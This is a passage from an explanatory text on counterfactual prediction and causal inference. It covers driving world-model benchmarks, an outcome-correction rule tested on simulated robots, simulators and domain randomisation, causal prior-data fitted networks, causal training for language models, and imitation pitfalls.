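Real driving never provides the correct video for comparison, so Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene repeatedly. They ran each scene three times:

- with the original path, to produce the log
- with the new path and everything else the same, to produce the true answer
- with the new path but without the event, such as the red car pulling out

The main score, the recovered fraction, compares a generated video with the last two runs. It is 1 for the true answer, 0 for the video without the event, and 0.5 for a video equally similar to both. The benchmark has 186 cases, each with 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. In the new path, the car speeds up, slows down or stops.

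The correction gives the model the evidence it was missing, without retraining. A separate program estimates the distance to each point in the frames from the rest of the log, which turns them into a three-dimensional scene. The method then computes how that scene would look from the car's new position. The world model fills in only what the original camera didn't see, such as the road behind a parked bus. In terms of the three steps, the recorded frames supply the hidden circumstances, moving the camera changes the action, and the world model helps complete the prediction.

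The table gives the recovered fractions for the two models tested, Vista and DrivingWorld, using one of the study's two measures of image similarity.

| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista, corrected | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
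| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Across both measures, overall scores rose from 0.24–0.38 to 0.64–0.70. The gain was largest for side streets, where the history gives the least warning. The simulated graphics differed from both models' training footage, which may have lowered their scores. But better graphics could not have given a model information about a car that hadn't yet appeared.

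Almost all of the gain came from moving the recorded scene into the new view. On Vista, this step alone raised the recovered fraction to 0.68. Letting the world model complete the picture mainly made it look better, and the world models did not become better at counterfactual reasoning.

A high recovered fraction is weak evidence on its own that a video shows the right event. When Zhang and colleagues supplied frames from a different case with a similar event, the recovered fraction was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld. A separate measure of visual difference from the true video more than doubled, which revealed the mismatch.

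The method also assumes that other road users do not react to the change. In the benchmark they follow fixed scripts, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to roughly the first second, since drivers take about that long to respond. After that, the driver of the red car might brake on seeing the other car accelerate. Because the new action would have caused this reaction, it would be wrong to copy his original movement from the log. The method therefore cannot answer many questions about who was to blame for a crash, since these often depend on what the other driver would have done.

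### Carrying over the prediction error

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler correction for cases where the outcome is a set of numbers, such as a position or a joint angle:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the old action

Suppose a model predicts 5 for the action taken and 2 for the alternative, and the observed outcome is 7. The rule gives 7 + 2 − 5 = 4. The outcome was 2 higher than predicted, and the rule assumes that the hidden disturbance would have added the same 2 under the other action.

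The rule is exact if the outcome is the sum of one amount from the action and another from the disturbance, and it doesn't require working out what the disturbance was. If the effect of changing the action differs from event to event, the rule's average squared error equals the variance of that effect. Yang and colleagues also derive this result. In the drug example, both drugs have an average score of 0.5, so the rule always predicts that a patient's score would have stayed the same. This is correct in the first world, but in the second, the rule's average squared error is four times what it would be if we ignored the patient's score and predicted 0.5.

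The predictions must also give the correct average effect of the action, so the conditions for learning from logged data still apply. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but the log doesn't record the current, a model trained on the log may mix the current's effect into its estimate of the effect of steering. The log must also contain examples of the alternative action in similar circumstances.

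### Why short times help

Suppose a boat's engine and a hidden current push it independently. At the first instant, changing the engine setting does not affect the current's push. The two affect each other only once the boat has reached a different place, where the current may be stronger or weaker.

For example, suppose the current gets 10% stronger with every metre along the river, and a higher engine setting moves the boat one metre further in a second. During that second, the boat is on average half a metre further along, so the current pushes it about 5% harder. The rule leaves out this extra push, so its error is about 5% of the drift it carries over. Over half a second, the boat gains half a metre and is on average a quarter of a metre further along, so the error is about 2.5% of the drift. Halving the time therefore halves the relative error and divides the relative squared error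 by four.

The study proves this pattern for smooth systems in which the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. It also proves that, over short times, no method using the same kind of data can guarantee a noticeably smaller error across all such systems. How short the time must be depends on the system. In one simulation of a boat in a current with eddies, the rule's squared error, using exact average predictions, was 8% of the error from ignoring the outcome when the eddies' shortest wavelength was five boat lengths. It rose to 49% when the researchers reduced that wavelength to 1.25 boat lengths.

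Longer intervals can also help if the system settles. If a motor moving a robot's finger to a set position always misses by the same small angle, the error is clearest after the finger has stopped moving. In a simulated robot hand, the rule became more accurate as the interval grew from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds.

### Results in simulated robots

The researchers tested the rule on four main simulated tasks: a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid. Each had a hidden disturbance, such as a motor that missed its target by a fixed amount. They trained models to predict the next image's features from the current image and an action, then converted those features into physical quantities. To get the true answer, they replayed each event in the simulator with the same disturbance but a different action. They used this answer only for scoring.

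| Method | Variance in the true answers explained |
|---|---|
| Learned model, ignoring the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Copying the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Learned model with the rule | 86–96% |

The most informative comparison is with the true simulator, which explained only about half of the variance when forecasting before the event. An imperfect model that used the observed outcome explained most of it. The researchers had set the disturbances to cause about half of the variance, so the size of the gain partly reflects their design. Weaker disturbances would leave less for the rule to correct.

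The rule needed more data for an underwater vehicle. It explained 71–74% of the variance with the standard 8,000 training episodes and 90–94% with sixteen times as many. Errors in the learned predictions probably caused most of the shortfall, because the rule would have explained nearly all of the variance with exact average predictions.

The researchers also used the rule to choose an action that would have reached a goal in the event just observed. These choices succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. The rule helped with later actions only if the disturbance persisted. Over three consecutive steps with the same fault, it raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when each step had a new disturbance, since the error from one gust of wind doesn't help predict the error from the next.

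The rule also needs suitable quantities to add and subtract. When applied to pixel brightness, it produces a blurred copy of the boat and a dark imprint instead of a boat in a new place. An underwater vehicle's pitch causes a similar problem when the model uses its cosine, which is the same whether the vehicle tilts up or down by 10°. The rule was exact when the model used the sine, which distinguishes the two directions.

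### A worn actuator and a missed contact

The rule can fail even in smooth physical systems. Suppose a worn actuator, the part of a machine that carries out commands, delivers 60% of every command. The model was trained on many actuators that deliver 80% on average, so it predicts 8 for a command of 10, but the actual result is 6. For a command of 20, the model predicts 16, and the rule subtracts the same shortfall of 2 to get 14. The true answer is 12, because the shortfall doubles to 4 when the command doubles.

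| New command | True result | Model's prediction, ignoring the outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| −10 | −6 | −8 | −10 |

At 20, the rule is wrong but better than ignoring the outcome. At 5, the rule and ignoring the outcome give equal errors, and for a command in the opposite direction the rule does worse. Shorter times don't help, because the wear changes the effect of the command from the first instant. When *Counterfactual World Models* tested faults of this kind on the robot hand, the learned model explained 41–42% of the variance without the rule. Applying the rule to the physical quantities lowered this to about −12%, which is worse than always predicting the average.

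If the fault had instead subtracted a fixed amount from every result, 14 would have been the right answer for a command of 20. The recorded event, a command of 10 that yielded 6, fits both faults. A log of many actuators can provide a warning, because varying wear spreads the results of large commands more widely than those of small ones. But an equal spread doesn't prove that the rule is safe, as the example of the two drugs shows.

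Contacts cause a different failure. Suppose a robot's finger pushes towards a block 10 cm away, and a hidden disturbance adds or subtracts 2 cm with equal probability. A 9 cm command moves the block 1 cm if the disturbance is positive and misses it otherwise, so the block moves 0.5 cm on average. A 7 cm command never reaches the block. If the longer push missed, the rule predicts that the shorter one would have moved the block by 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 cm, towards the finger. In simulations of a block that a robot might or might not touch, the rule did worse than ignoring the recorded outcome, even with exact average predictions. Sudden impacts and motors that reach their maximum force can cause similar errors.

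Yang and colleagues propose a model for such cases that infers the objects' mass and friction from the recorded event, then recomputes which objects would touch under the new action. This could handle contacts that appear or disappear, but they have published only the design of their experiments, not the results. The link between actions must still come from the model's assumed structure, because their proof shows that it cannot come from the data.

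A second trial can help if the fault lasts. An engineer could send the worn actuator a command of 20 immediately after the command of 10. A result of 12 would suggest that the fault scales the command, while a result of 14 would suggest that it subtracts a fixed amount. If the cause was a gust of wind, it is over before anyone can repeat the trial, so the answer depends on knowing how wind acts on the machine.

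## Training on generated data: what a simulator can and cannot add

In a simulator, an engineer can repeat exactly the same gust of wind and send the machine a different command, which is impossible with real wind. By running every command in every simulated wind, the engineer can generate data with full overlap and no hidden confounders, unless someone adds them. The results depend on the equations the developers wrote, the real data they used to set the constants, and random numbers. The random numbers contain no information about wind, so any facts about the world in the generated data come from the developers' assumptions or the real data.

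The shop log has no days on which the manager charged a high price while competitors' prices were low. A simulator can generate a million days with that combination of prices, but someone first has to specify how often sales are good on them. If the true rate is 0.2 and that person enters 0.4, a network trained on the simulated days will learn 0.4 very precisely.

Generated data can still be useful, because rules and measurements have consequences that nobody has worked out. AlphaZero learned to play chess from games against itself, although those games added no information beyond the rules. Developers use generated data to fill in actions missing from a log, to teach networks a general method of estimating effects, and to enlarge a model's training set with its own outputs.

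### Fitting a simulator to a log

Suppose developers want to train a program that decides when a car should brake. Their log covers only slow driving in town, so they write a simulator in which

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The delay is the time before the brakes respond. To fit the simulator, the developers run it at the speeds in the log and adjust the delay and deceleration until the simulated distances match the recorded ones. In this invented log, every stop starts at 10 metres per second and takes 10 metres, so at least two combinations of delay and deceleration fit it perfectly.

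| | Delay | Deceleration | Stop from 10 m/s | Stop from 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.2 s | 6.25 m/s² | 10 m | 78 m |
| Setting B | 0.4 s | 8.33 m/s² | 10 m | 66 m |

The simulator can generate any number of stops from 30 metres per second, but we can't tell from the log which setting is right for them. If the equation is correct, accurate measurements of stops from two different speeds would identify the right setting, because the delay adds a distance proportional to the speed and the braking adds a distance proportional to the square of the speed.

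Other drivers are harder to simulate than brakes, because no equation describes them. Developers usually train a model on recorded traffic instead, which brings back confounding. Cars in neighbouring lanes often slow down together because the light ahead has turned red. If the recording omits the light, the model may learn that a driver slows down whenever the car alongside does. In the simulator, braking one car would then slow its neighbour, which wouldn't happen on an open road.

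### Varying the settings and measuring the gap

If several settings are consistent with the log, developers can train the program on all of them, a technique called domain randomisation. A program trained only on setting B would learn to start braking 66 metres before an obstacle when driving at 30 metres per second. If setting A is the true one, the car would still be moving at about 12 metres per second when it hit the obstacle. A program trained on both settings and penalised heavily for collisions would learn to start braking at 78 metres, which is earlier than necessary if B is true. A program that keeps a record of how the car responded to earlier braking can avoid some of this extra caution, since a few gentle stops from different speeds would reveal which setting is true.

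The protection covers only variations that the developers included. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would need 118.5 metres, and neither setting prepares the program for that.

Developers measure the gap between simulator and reality by sending the same commands to both and comparing the results. The commands should differ from those used for fitting. Both settings have zero error at 10 metres per second, but a single stop from 30 metres per second on a test track would show that one of them is wrong by 12 metres. Developers can also run the finished program in both places and compare how often it succeeds. The acceptable gap depends on the decision. A simulator that makes every stop five metres too short may still rank three sets of brakes correctly, but it is dangerous to use for choosing when to brake.

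### Generating dangerous traffic

Collisions are so rare in recorded driving that developers often generate them. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and looks for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction. It gives each candidate a score. For a car whose path crosses the test car's, the score is the two cars' relative speed divided by the sum of half a second and the gap between their arrival times. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, a gap of half a second gives a score of 10, and a gap of two seconds gives 4. The method generally changes the behaviour of the road user with the highest score.

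A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic then generates new paths for everyone by removing random noise in steps. During these steps, the method pulls the chosen car towards the point of conflict and shrinks the difference in arrival times. The other cars respond as the model predicts. In long simulations, 22.7% of the scenes ended in a collision, compared with 12.3% for the strongest earlier method. The generated paths also stayed slightly closer to the recorded ones, with an average distance of 1.88 against 2.09.

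These results, all from simulation, show that the method finds collisions efficiently without straying far from the recorded paths, which makes it useful for finding faults in a driving program. They can't be used to estimate how often such collisions happen on the road, because the method deliberately makes them more common. The other drivers' reactions are also uncertain, because the model learned them from logs with hardly any near-collisions and is extrapolating in the most dangerous moments. A developer who trained a car on these scenes would need track tests or recordings of real near-collisions to find out whether people swerve and brake as the model predicts.

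### Teaching a network to estimate effects

A traffic simulator represents one part of the world. Researchers have also built generators that produce millions of unrelated causal systems, most of which don't resemble any particular real system, so that a network can learn to estimate the effect of an action from a table of records. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) is a practical introduction to these networks, which estimate effects from new tables without further training.

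Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one as follows:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random, including its diagram, equations and hidden inputs.
2. Run it to produce a table of observational data, with one column for the action, one for the outcome and others for recorded circumstances.
3. Generate some new cases from the same system, set the action from outside, and compute the outcomes.
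4. Give the network the whole table, together with the circumstances and action of a new case, and have it output a probability for each possible outcome.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to raise the probability of the outcome that the system produced.
6. Repeat with a new system.

The network never receives the diagram or the equations. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and a user supplies a real table in place of the artificial one. The network has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

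If the training works perfectly, the network's answer for a table D is

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ<sub>ψ</sub> P(y | do(t), x, ψ) P(ψ | x, D)

Here ψ stands for an artificial system, t for the action and x for the circumstances of the new case. The formula averages the answers across all the artificial systems. (With continuous equations the sum becomes an integral.) Each system's weight depends on how common it is in training and how well it fits the data. A system that never occurs in training has a weight of zero, however well it fits. Statisticians call the distribution of systems before anyone looks at the data a prior. Networks of this kind are called prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs.

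In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) chose a narrower prior. They took tables from a public collection or generated them, and picked some columns as the circumstances and two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the circumstances then set each case's probability of treatment. This probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every training system has overlap, and it depends only on the recorded circumstances, so there are no hidden confounders.

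They justify this choice by proving that, as the table grows, the average prediction converges to the truth for almost every system in the prior if and only if the prior contains only identified effects. They conclude that developers should first exclude the systems whose effects the data can't determine, then make the prior as broad as possible.

Other networks leave more to the user. CausalFM, the network in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), has separate versions for adjustment, the front-door formula and instruments, and the user must decide which applies. *Use What You Know* (2026) lets users enter whatever they know about which variables influence which.

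| Network | Hidden confounders in the training systems | Supplied by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Allowed | Table |
| CausalPFN | None | Table |
| CausalFM | Depends on the version | Table and choice of version |
| *Use What You Know* | Allowed | Table and any known causal order |

### The shop without its competitors' prices

Suppose the shop's owner gives a network like CausalPFN the original log without the column for competitors' prices. Sales were good on 65% of high-price days and 63% of low-price days. In every training system that could have produced this table, the effect equals the raw difference, so the network should estimate about +0.02, although the true effect is −0.30.

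The network's uncertainty estimate would not reveal the error. An ordinary 95% interval for the raw difference runs from about −0.04 to +0.08 with 1,000 days of data, and would run from +0.014 to +0.026 with 100,000 days. More data makes the wrong answer look more certain because the interval is calculated as if there were no hidden confounders.

A prior that allows hidden confounders changes the answer by an amount that depends on how common the prior makes them. For simplicity, suppose only two kinds of training system fit the shop's table, one without confounding and one identical to the real shop. If they are equally common, the formula gives a 55% chance of good sales at a high price and 69% at a low one, a difference of −0.14. If nine in ten are unconfounded, the difference is −0.01. Both systems fit the log equally well, so even a million more days of data would not change these answers.

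Another difficulty with the equal mixture is that a network that predicts outcomes would output 55% and 69%, which don't show that the effect may be +0.02 or −0.30. The network would have to output a distribution for the effect itself or for the average outcome under each action to show this. CausalPFN outputs distributions for the average outcomes, but its prior leaves out the confounded shop.

In Robertson and colleagues' test with a hidden confounder, their network gave wide ranges of outcomes, which contained the true outcome about as often as they should. It also predicted better than the other methods, perhaps because the shapes of the artificial equations leave patterns in the data that make some effects more likely than others. Two columns of yes-or-no values, like the shop's, contain no such patterns. The ranges were right on average over artificial systems that resembled the training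 systems. For a real shop, they would be right only if hidden confounders were about as common and as strong in similar shops as in the generator.

*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) goes further, claiming that all existing causal PFNs give only a single number, with no sign of whether the data determine the effect. The claim is too strong, since Do-PFN and CausalPFN both output distributions, but it is a fair warning about CausalPFN and hidden confounders.

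### How the estimators perform

In tests on more than 1,000 artificial datasets, Do-PFN was about as accurate as methods that received the true diagram. Robertson and colleagues also trained a second network on the same systems to predict ordinary records instead of the results of interventions. It did significantly worse, so training on simulated interventions improved accuracy. Two further tests used real data on smartphone sales and law students, but the correct answers came from equations fitted to an agreed diagram, so the results show agreement with that diagram rather than with an experiment.

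Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on 310 tasks, most of which combined real circumstances with artificial outcomes. It had the best average rank for estimating effects that vary with people's circumstances, at 2.30 compared with 3.57 for the next method. For average effects, it performed about as well as two conventional methods.

CausalPFN was also tested on real outcomes from five large marketing trials. The task was to rank customers by how much an advertisement would influence them, so that a company could decide whom to target. On samples of 50,000 customers (64,000 in one trial), CausalPFN averaged 0.952 on a scale where the best method for each task scores 1, and the best conventional method averaged 0.944. Its performance dropped on the full tables, which have about a million rows in four of the trials. The results are encouraging evidence that training on artificial systems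 carries over to real customers. But the companies had chosen at random who saw the advertisements, so the trials, like the training systems, had no hidden confounders.

When the researchers trained a version on one family of equations and tested it on another, it was severely overconfident. They corrected this by widening its intervals to cover enough of the outcomes in the table. In the shop, that correction would change little, because 0.65 and 0.63 match the recorded outcomes almost exactly.

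*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the shop's problem. The researchers generated 40 artificial systems and gave each estimator the same cases with different columns. One version of the table included the confounder, and another included only the step through which the action works, as in the front-door example. They also paired TabPFN, a network trained on artificial tables for ordinary prediction, with the formula that suits each version.

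| Method | Squared error, confounder recorded | Squared error, confounder missing | Received the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 | No |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 | No |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 | Yes |
| TabPFN with the matching formula | 0.143 | 0.154 | Yes |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled without the confounder, as expected from its training. Do-PFN's error hardly changed, but part of this stability may come from responding too little to the data, since its estimates tracked the change poorly when Jung and colleagues doubled the true effect. Its prior could be one reason. *Use What You Know*, which uses a similar prior, checked 10,000 systems with linear equations and found a detectable difference between the records and the results of an intervention in only 14.74% of them. A network trained mostly on such systems would perform well in training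 by predicting small effects.

TabPFN with the matching formula had the lowest error in both versions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a newer version of TabPFN than the causal networks did, and chose the formula knowing how the systems worked. CausalFM did best when there was an instrument. Still, an analyst who knows the diagram probably gains more from applying the right formula than from relying on a network to find it. The formula also makes the assumption visible, whereas a PFN's assumption is built into a generator that most users will never read.

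A gap in the prior doesn't always cause failure. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes a model that estimates the effects of treatment sequences. The fixed schedules used in training were treating at every step, never treating, and treating only for the first few steps. On two new schedules, treating at every other step and treating only at the first and last steps, the model's errors were comparable to those of two strong conventional methods. However, a new sequence of familiar treatments departs less from the training data than a hidden cause that no training system contained.

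### Both outcomes of one artificial event

A generator can also produce the outcomes of the same case under two actions with all the hidden inputs held fixed, which no experiment can do. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict such pairs. Most earlier networks, including Do-PFN and CausalPFN, learned from one outcome at a time, so estimating the spread of individual effects from them required treating the two outcomes as independent. CausalFM avoids that assumption by predicting the individual effect directly, but it doesn't predict either outcome.

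How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₀, the variance of the individual effects is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Suppose a treatment raises a score by 5 points on average, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 both with and without it. If a patient's two possible scores are independent, the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 14, and the treatment harms 36% of patients. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the effects is 4.5, and the treatment harms 13%.

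In most of their tests, training on pairs improved both the estimates and the statements of uncertainty. Danisman and colleagues argue that the network gives more weight to artificial systems that fit the data, so its estimate of the correlation improves as the table grows. This helps only when systems with one correlation fit the data better than systems with another. In the earlier example of two drugs, where the second score equals the first in one world and mirrors it in the other, both worlds fit every possible trial. No trial could correct the network's answer, which would reflect how often each kind of world occurred in its training.

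### Causal simulators for language models

Language models can answer what-if questions incorrectly even when told exactly how the system works. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates practice questions for this skill. A language model writes a structural causal model as a Python program, adding one variable at a time, and software checks the program after each addition. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about predictions, interventions, hidden inputs or counterfactuals. The model being trained receives a description of the system and a question, and earns a reward if its answer matches the program's.

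Most of the training systems have variables with meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't answer from prior knowledge of medicine or economics. The training still improved its answers to medical questions and to questions about systems described in ordinary language. Trained models also did better than larger models from the same family that lacked this training.

These results concern reasoning from mechanisms that the prompt states in full. A model trained this way might correctly work out what a price rise would do if it is given a rule for how customers respond, but the practice questions contain no information about how customers actually respond.

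The method can also turn existing knowledge into programs, which can introduce errors about the world. Astorga and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to convert a scoring system for strokes into a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it built the program step by step, compared with 20 when it wrote the program all at once. Automatic checks would catch some failures, but if a wrong program passed them, every answer computed from it would be treated as correct in training.

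### Training on a model's own outputs

Astorga and colleagues also found that a language model could improve by practising on causal systems it had written itself. A model can't learn facts about the world from its own guesses, but it could improve here because Python computed the answers, much as the rules of chess determine the result of a game that AlphaZero plays against itself.

Without such a check, training on a model's own outputs can make its errors harder to remove. Suppose the shop's model predicts good sales on 65% of days if the owner always charges a high price, when the true figure is 45%. The owner then charges a high price on 1,000 randomly chosen days and finds the correct 45%. If he adds 9,000 high-price days generated by the old model and trains a new model on the mixture, the new model will predict 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 65% = 63%, so the experiment corrects the estimate by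 only two points. A third model trained only on the second model's outputs would retain nothing of the experiment beyond that two-point correction.

Rare events can also disappear. If something happens on 1% of days, a generated sample of 100 days has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample may learn that the event never happens, and will then leave it out of the data it generates for the next model. Larger samples slow this loss, and keeping the original records in every round prevents it, as long as the generated data doesn't greatly outnumber them.

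A check helps to the extent that it catches the model's errors. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 60 are right. If a check accepts all the right answers and rejects 36 of the 40 wrong ones, 64 answers remain, and 94% of them are right. If the check is the model's own confidence, and the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, only 60% of the accepted answers are right. A second model trained on the same records may be little better as a check, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

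The check also has to address the question at hand. Running a program in Python can confirm that an answer follows from the program, but not that the program describes the shop correctly. The owner can check predictions about the effect of a price against records from days when the price was set at random. He should keep those days out of the training data so he can test each new model on them.

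## Learning from text and from records of other agents' experiments

A shop owner who has never set a price at random can still read about a shop that did. A table of prices and sales records only what happened, but a trade magazine may also report an experimental result (a chain raised its toothpaste price in randomly chosen branches and sold less there), a mechanism (customers compare prices with the shop across the road) or a counterfactual judgement (last month's sales would have held up at the old price). A language model trains on all three kinds of statement when it learns to predict the next word.

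*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with altitude and temperature. Someone with only thermometer readings from cities and mountains has to work out from the numbers which variable affects the other. Someone with an encyclopaedia can read that air is colder higher up, because other people have already done the measuring and reasoning.

### Pearl's revised view

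Pearl changed his mind about language models for this reason. In the interview where he made his remark about chess, he told Mackenzie that the restrictions of his hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is still true, because it concerns only records of the variables. In the two-lamp example, one sentence from the electrician would reveal the wiring.

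Pearl gave ChatGPT a firing-squad story in which a captain signals to two soldiers, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. The correct answer is no, because the second soldier's shot was enough to kill him. ChatGPT first warned that shooting people is dangerous, but after several prompts it gave the right answer and the right reason. Pearl still believed that it had no causal model of its own to fit new knowledge into. He expected that it would need the same prompting all over again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

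Text is also a flawed source of causal facts, partly because some of it is false. Zečević and colleagues mention a 2012 study that found a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head. National wealth is a more likely explanation than chocolate, but a model's answer may depend on which explanation people wrote down more often. Writers also leave things out. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that people mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely write that two events were unrelated. They suggest this is one reason GPT models in a 2023 evaluation often named causes where there were none.

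### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues accept that learning from text avoids the theorem's limit, but deny that this makes language models causal. They describe a structural causal model whose variables are facts about other causal systems. One variable might be the fact that altitude lowers temperature, and another might be an encyclopaedia's statement of that fact. A language model trained on the encyclopaedia can then learn a correlation between a question about mountains and the correct answer. They conjecture that language models rely on something like this whenever they answer a causal question correctly, and call such models causal parrots.

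Pearl proposed a test in which a machine hears a simple story and answers causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old would, and he predicted that deep learning systems trained only on observations would fail. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen objects that anyone can observe the word "counterfactual", even though counterfactuals themselves are unobservable. A system limited to associations between words can therefore learn which answers follow which stories, and it could pass without contradicting any theorem. But he concludes that the test is at fault, since a system could pass it while depending entirely on people's descriptions of what they found by acting and imagining.

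Tiehen and the parrots paper therefore agree that a language model can give correct answers to what-if questions, and both trace those answers to human authors. Zečević and colleagues define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. Someone who asks whether smoking causes cancer has no reason to mind that the model got the answer from a textbook. The dispute matters in practice for questions that no textbook covers, so it helps to separate three tasks.

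| Task | Example | Source of the causal information |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known effect | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | The training text |
| Computing an effect from a stated diagram | Given these success rates, and a diagram in which competitors' prices affect both our price and our sales, what does a high price do? | The question |
| Finding an effect nobody has reported | What will a high price do in this shop? | New experiments, or records with assumptions |

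A parrot could manage the first task. If language models can only recite, they should fail at the other two.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first paper to show that a learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting solely from records of other agents' experiments and use it on new problems. Earlier studies had mostly trained agents on their own interventions, which left open whether they could learn from other agents' records.

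The simplest task has five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new causal diagram with new arrow strengths. The agent gets five steps to set variables and watch the others, and then has to make one named variable as large as possible. The training records came from an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the diagram from the results, and chose the best action. The agent learned only to predict the expert's next action, and never acted during training.

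In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests E depended mainly on D. An agent that had memorised which variables matter for E would have ignored D, but the trained agent earned close to the maximum reward. It also chose the best action more often than simple rules such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E. To succeed, the agent had to set variables in the new system rather than only watch it.

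In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

A harder task used images of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. The agent earns a reward for picking up the odd one out only if it is unique in the relevant feature, which changes from episode to episode. The agent can use a wand to make an object unique in one feature, then test whether picking it up earns a reward. On this task, the agents learned much better if they also had to predict a written explanation of each result, such as that shape was the relevant feature.

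Explanations had an even larger effect when the records were completely confounded. Every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so three different rules fitted the records equally well. Agents trained with explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three features, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied the assumption needed to decide between the rules. But the records could not have contradicted a false explanation, so an agent trained with one would have learned the wrong rule just as readily.

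Lampinen and colleagues also turned the same task into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They put four worked episodes in the prompt, in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, and then tested the model on an episode in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the third feature only when the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This is stronger evidence against the parrot view than any correct answer about smoking, because the prompt did not contain the answer and the model had to use the results of its own trials.

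The results also correct the common description of language models as learning from observational data. Replying to Pearl's older view, Lampinen and colleagues argue that an experiment is still an experiment when someone reads about it instead of performing it. The systems they tested were small, though, with a handful of variables, no feedback loops and few possible experiments. They expect agents that also train on their own actions to do better.

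### When a model takes its own action as evidence

The expert in the five-variable task learned what it needed by experimenting, and the record included those experiments, so the expert had no relevant knowledge that the record lacked. Imitation can fail badly when the expert knew something that the record omits, as *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) explains.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. An expert knows where it is and always opens that door. In the records, the expert opens door 1 in half of the episodes and door 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time. A model trained on these records learns to open each door half the time and to predict a prize whichever door it opens. This prediction is always correct for the expert's episodes, but when the model opens a door itself, it will find the prize only half the time.

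The location of the prize, L, is a confounder, so the right prediction comes from the adjustment formula:

P(prize | do(open 1)) = Σ<sub>L</sub> P(prize | open 1, L) P(L) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The expert's choice to open door 1 is evidence that the prize is there, but the model's own choice is not if it chooses without knowing where the prize is. A model that doesn't distinguish its own actions from the expert's will mistakenly treat both choices as evidence.

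When the model has only one door to open, the result at least shows that it was wrong. The error can persist if the results are noisy. Suppose the better door has a prize on 60% of days and the other on 40%, and the expert opens the better one 90% of the time. The model has learned these figures correctly, but not which door is better. Each day without a prize behind door 1 should multiply the odds that door 1 is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the model also treats its own choice of door 1 as if the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by a further 0.9/0.1, or nine.

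| | Correct probability that door 1 is better | Probability if the model counts its own choices as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first choice | 50% | 50% |
| After opening door 1 and finding nothing | 40% | 86% |
| After doing so again | 31% | 97% |

Two failures in a row have raised the model's probability that it is at the right door to nearly 1. More records of the expert would not help, because they would only confirm that experts usually open the better door.

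Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a slot machine that has several levers, in three runs of 20 rounds each. A model that counted its own actions as evidence settled on the wrong lever in two of the runs. A model that treated its actions as interventions tried more levers at first and settled on the best one in all three. The simulation is only an illustration, but the result follows from the mathematics.

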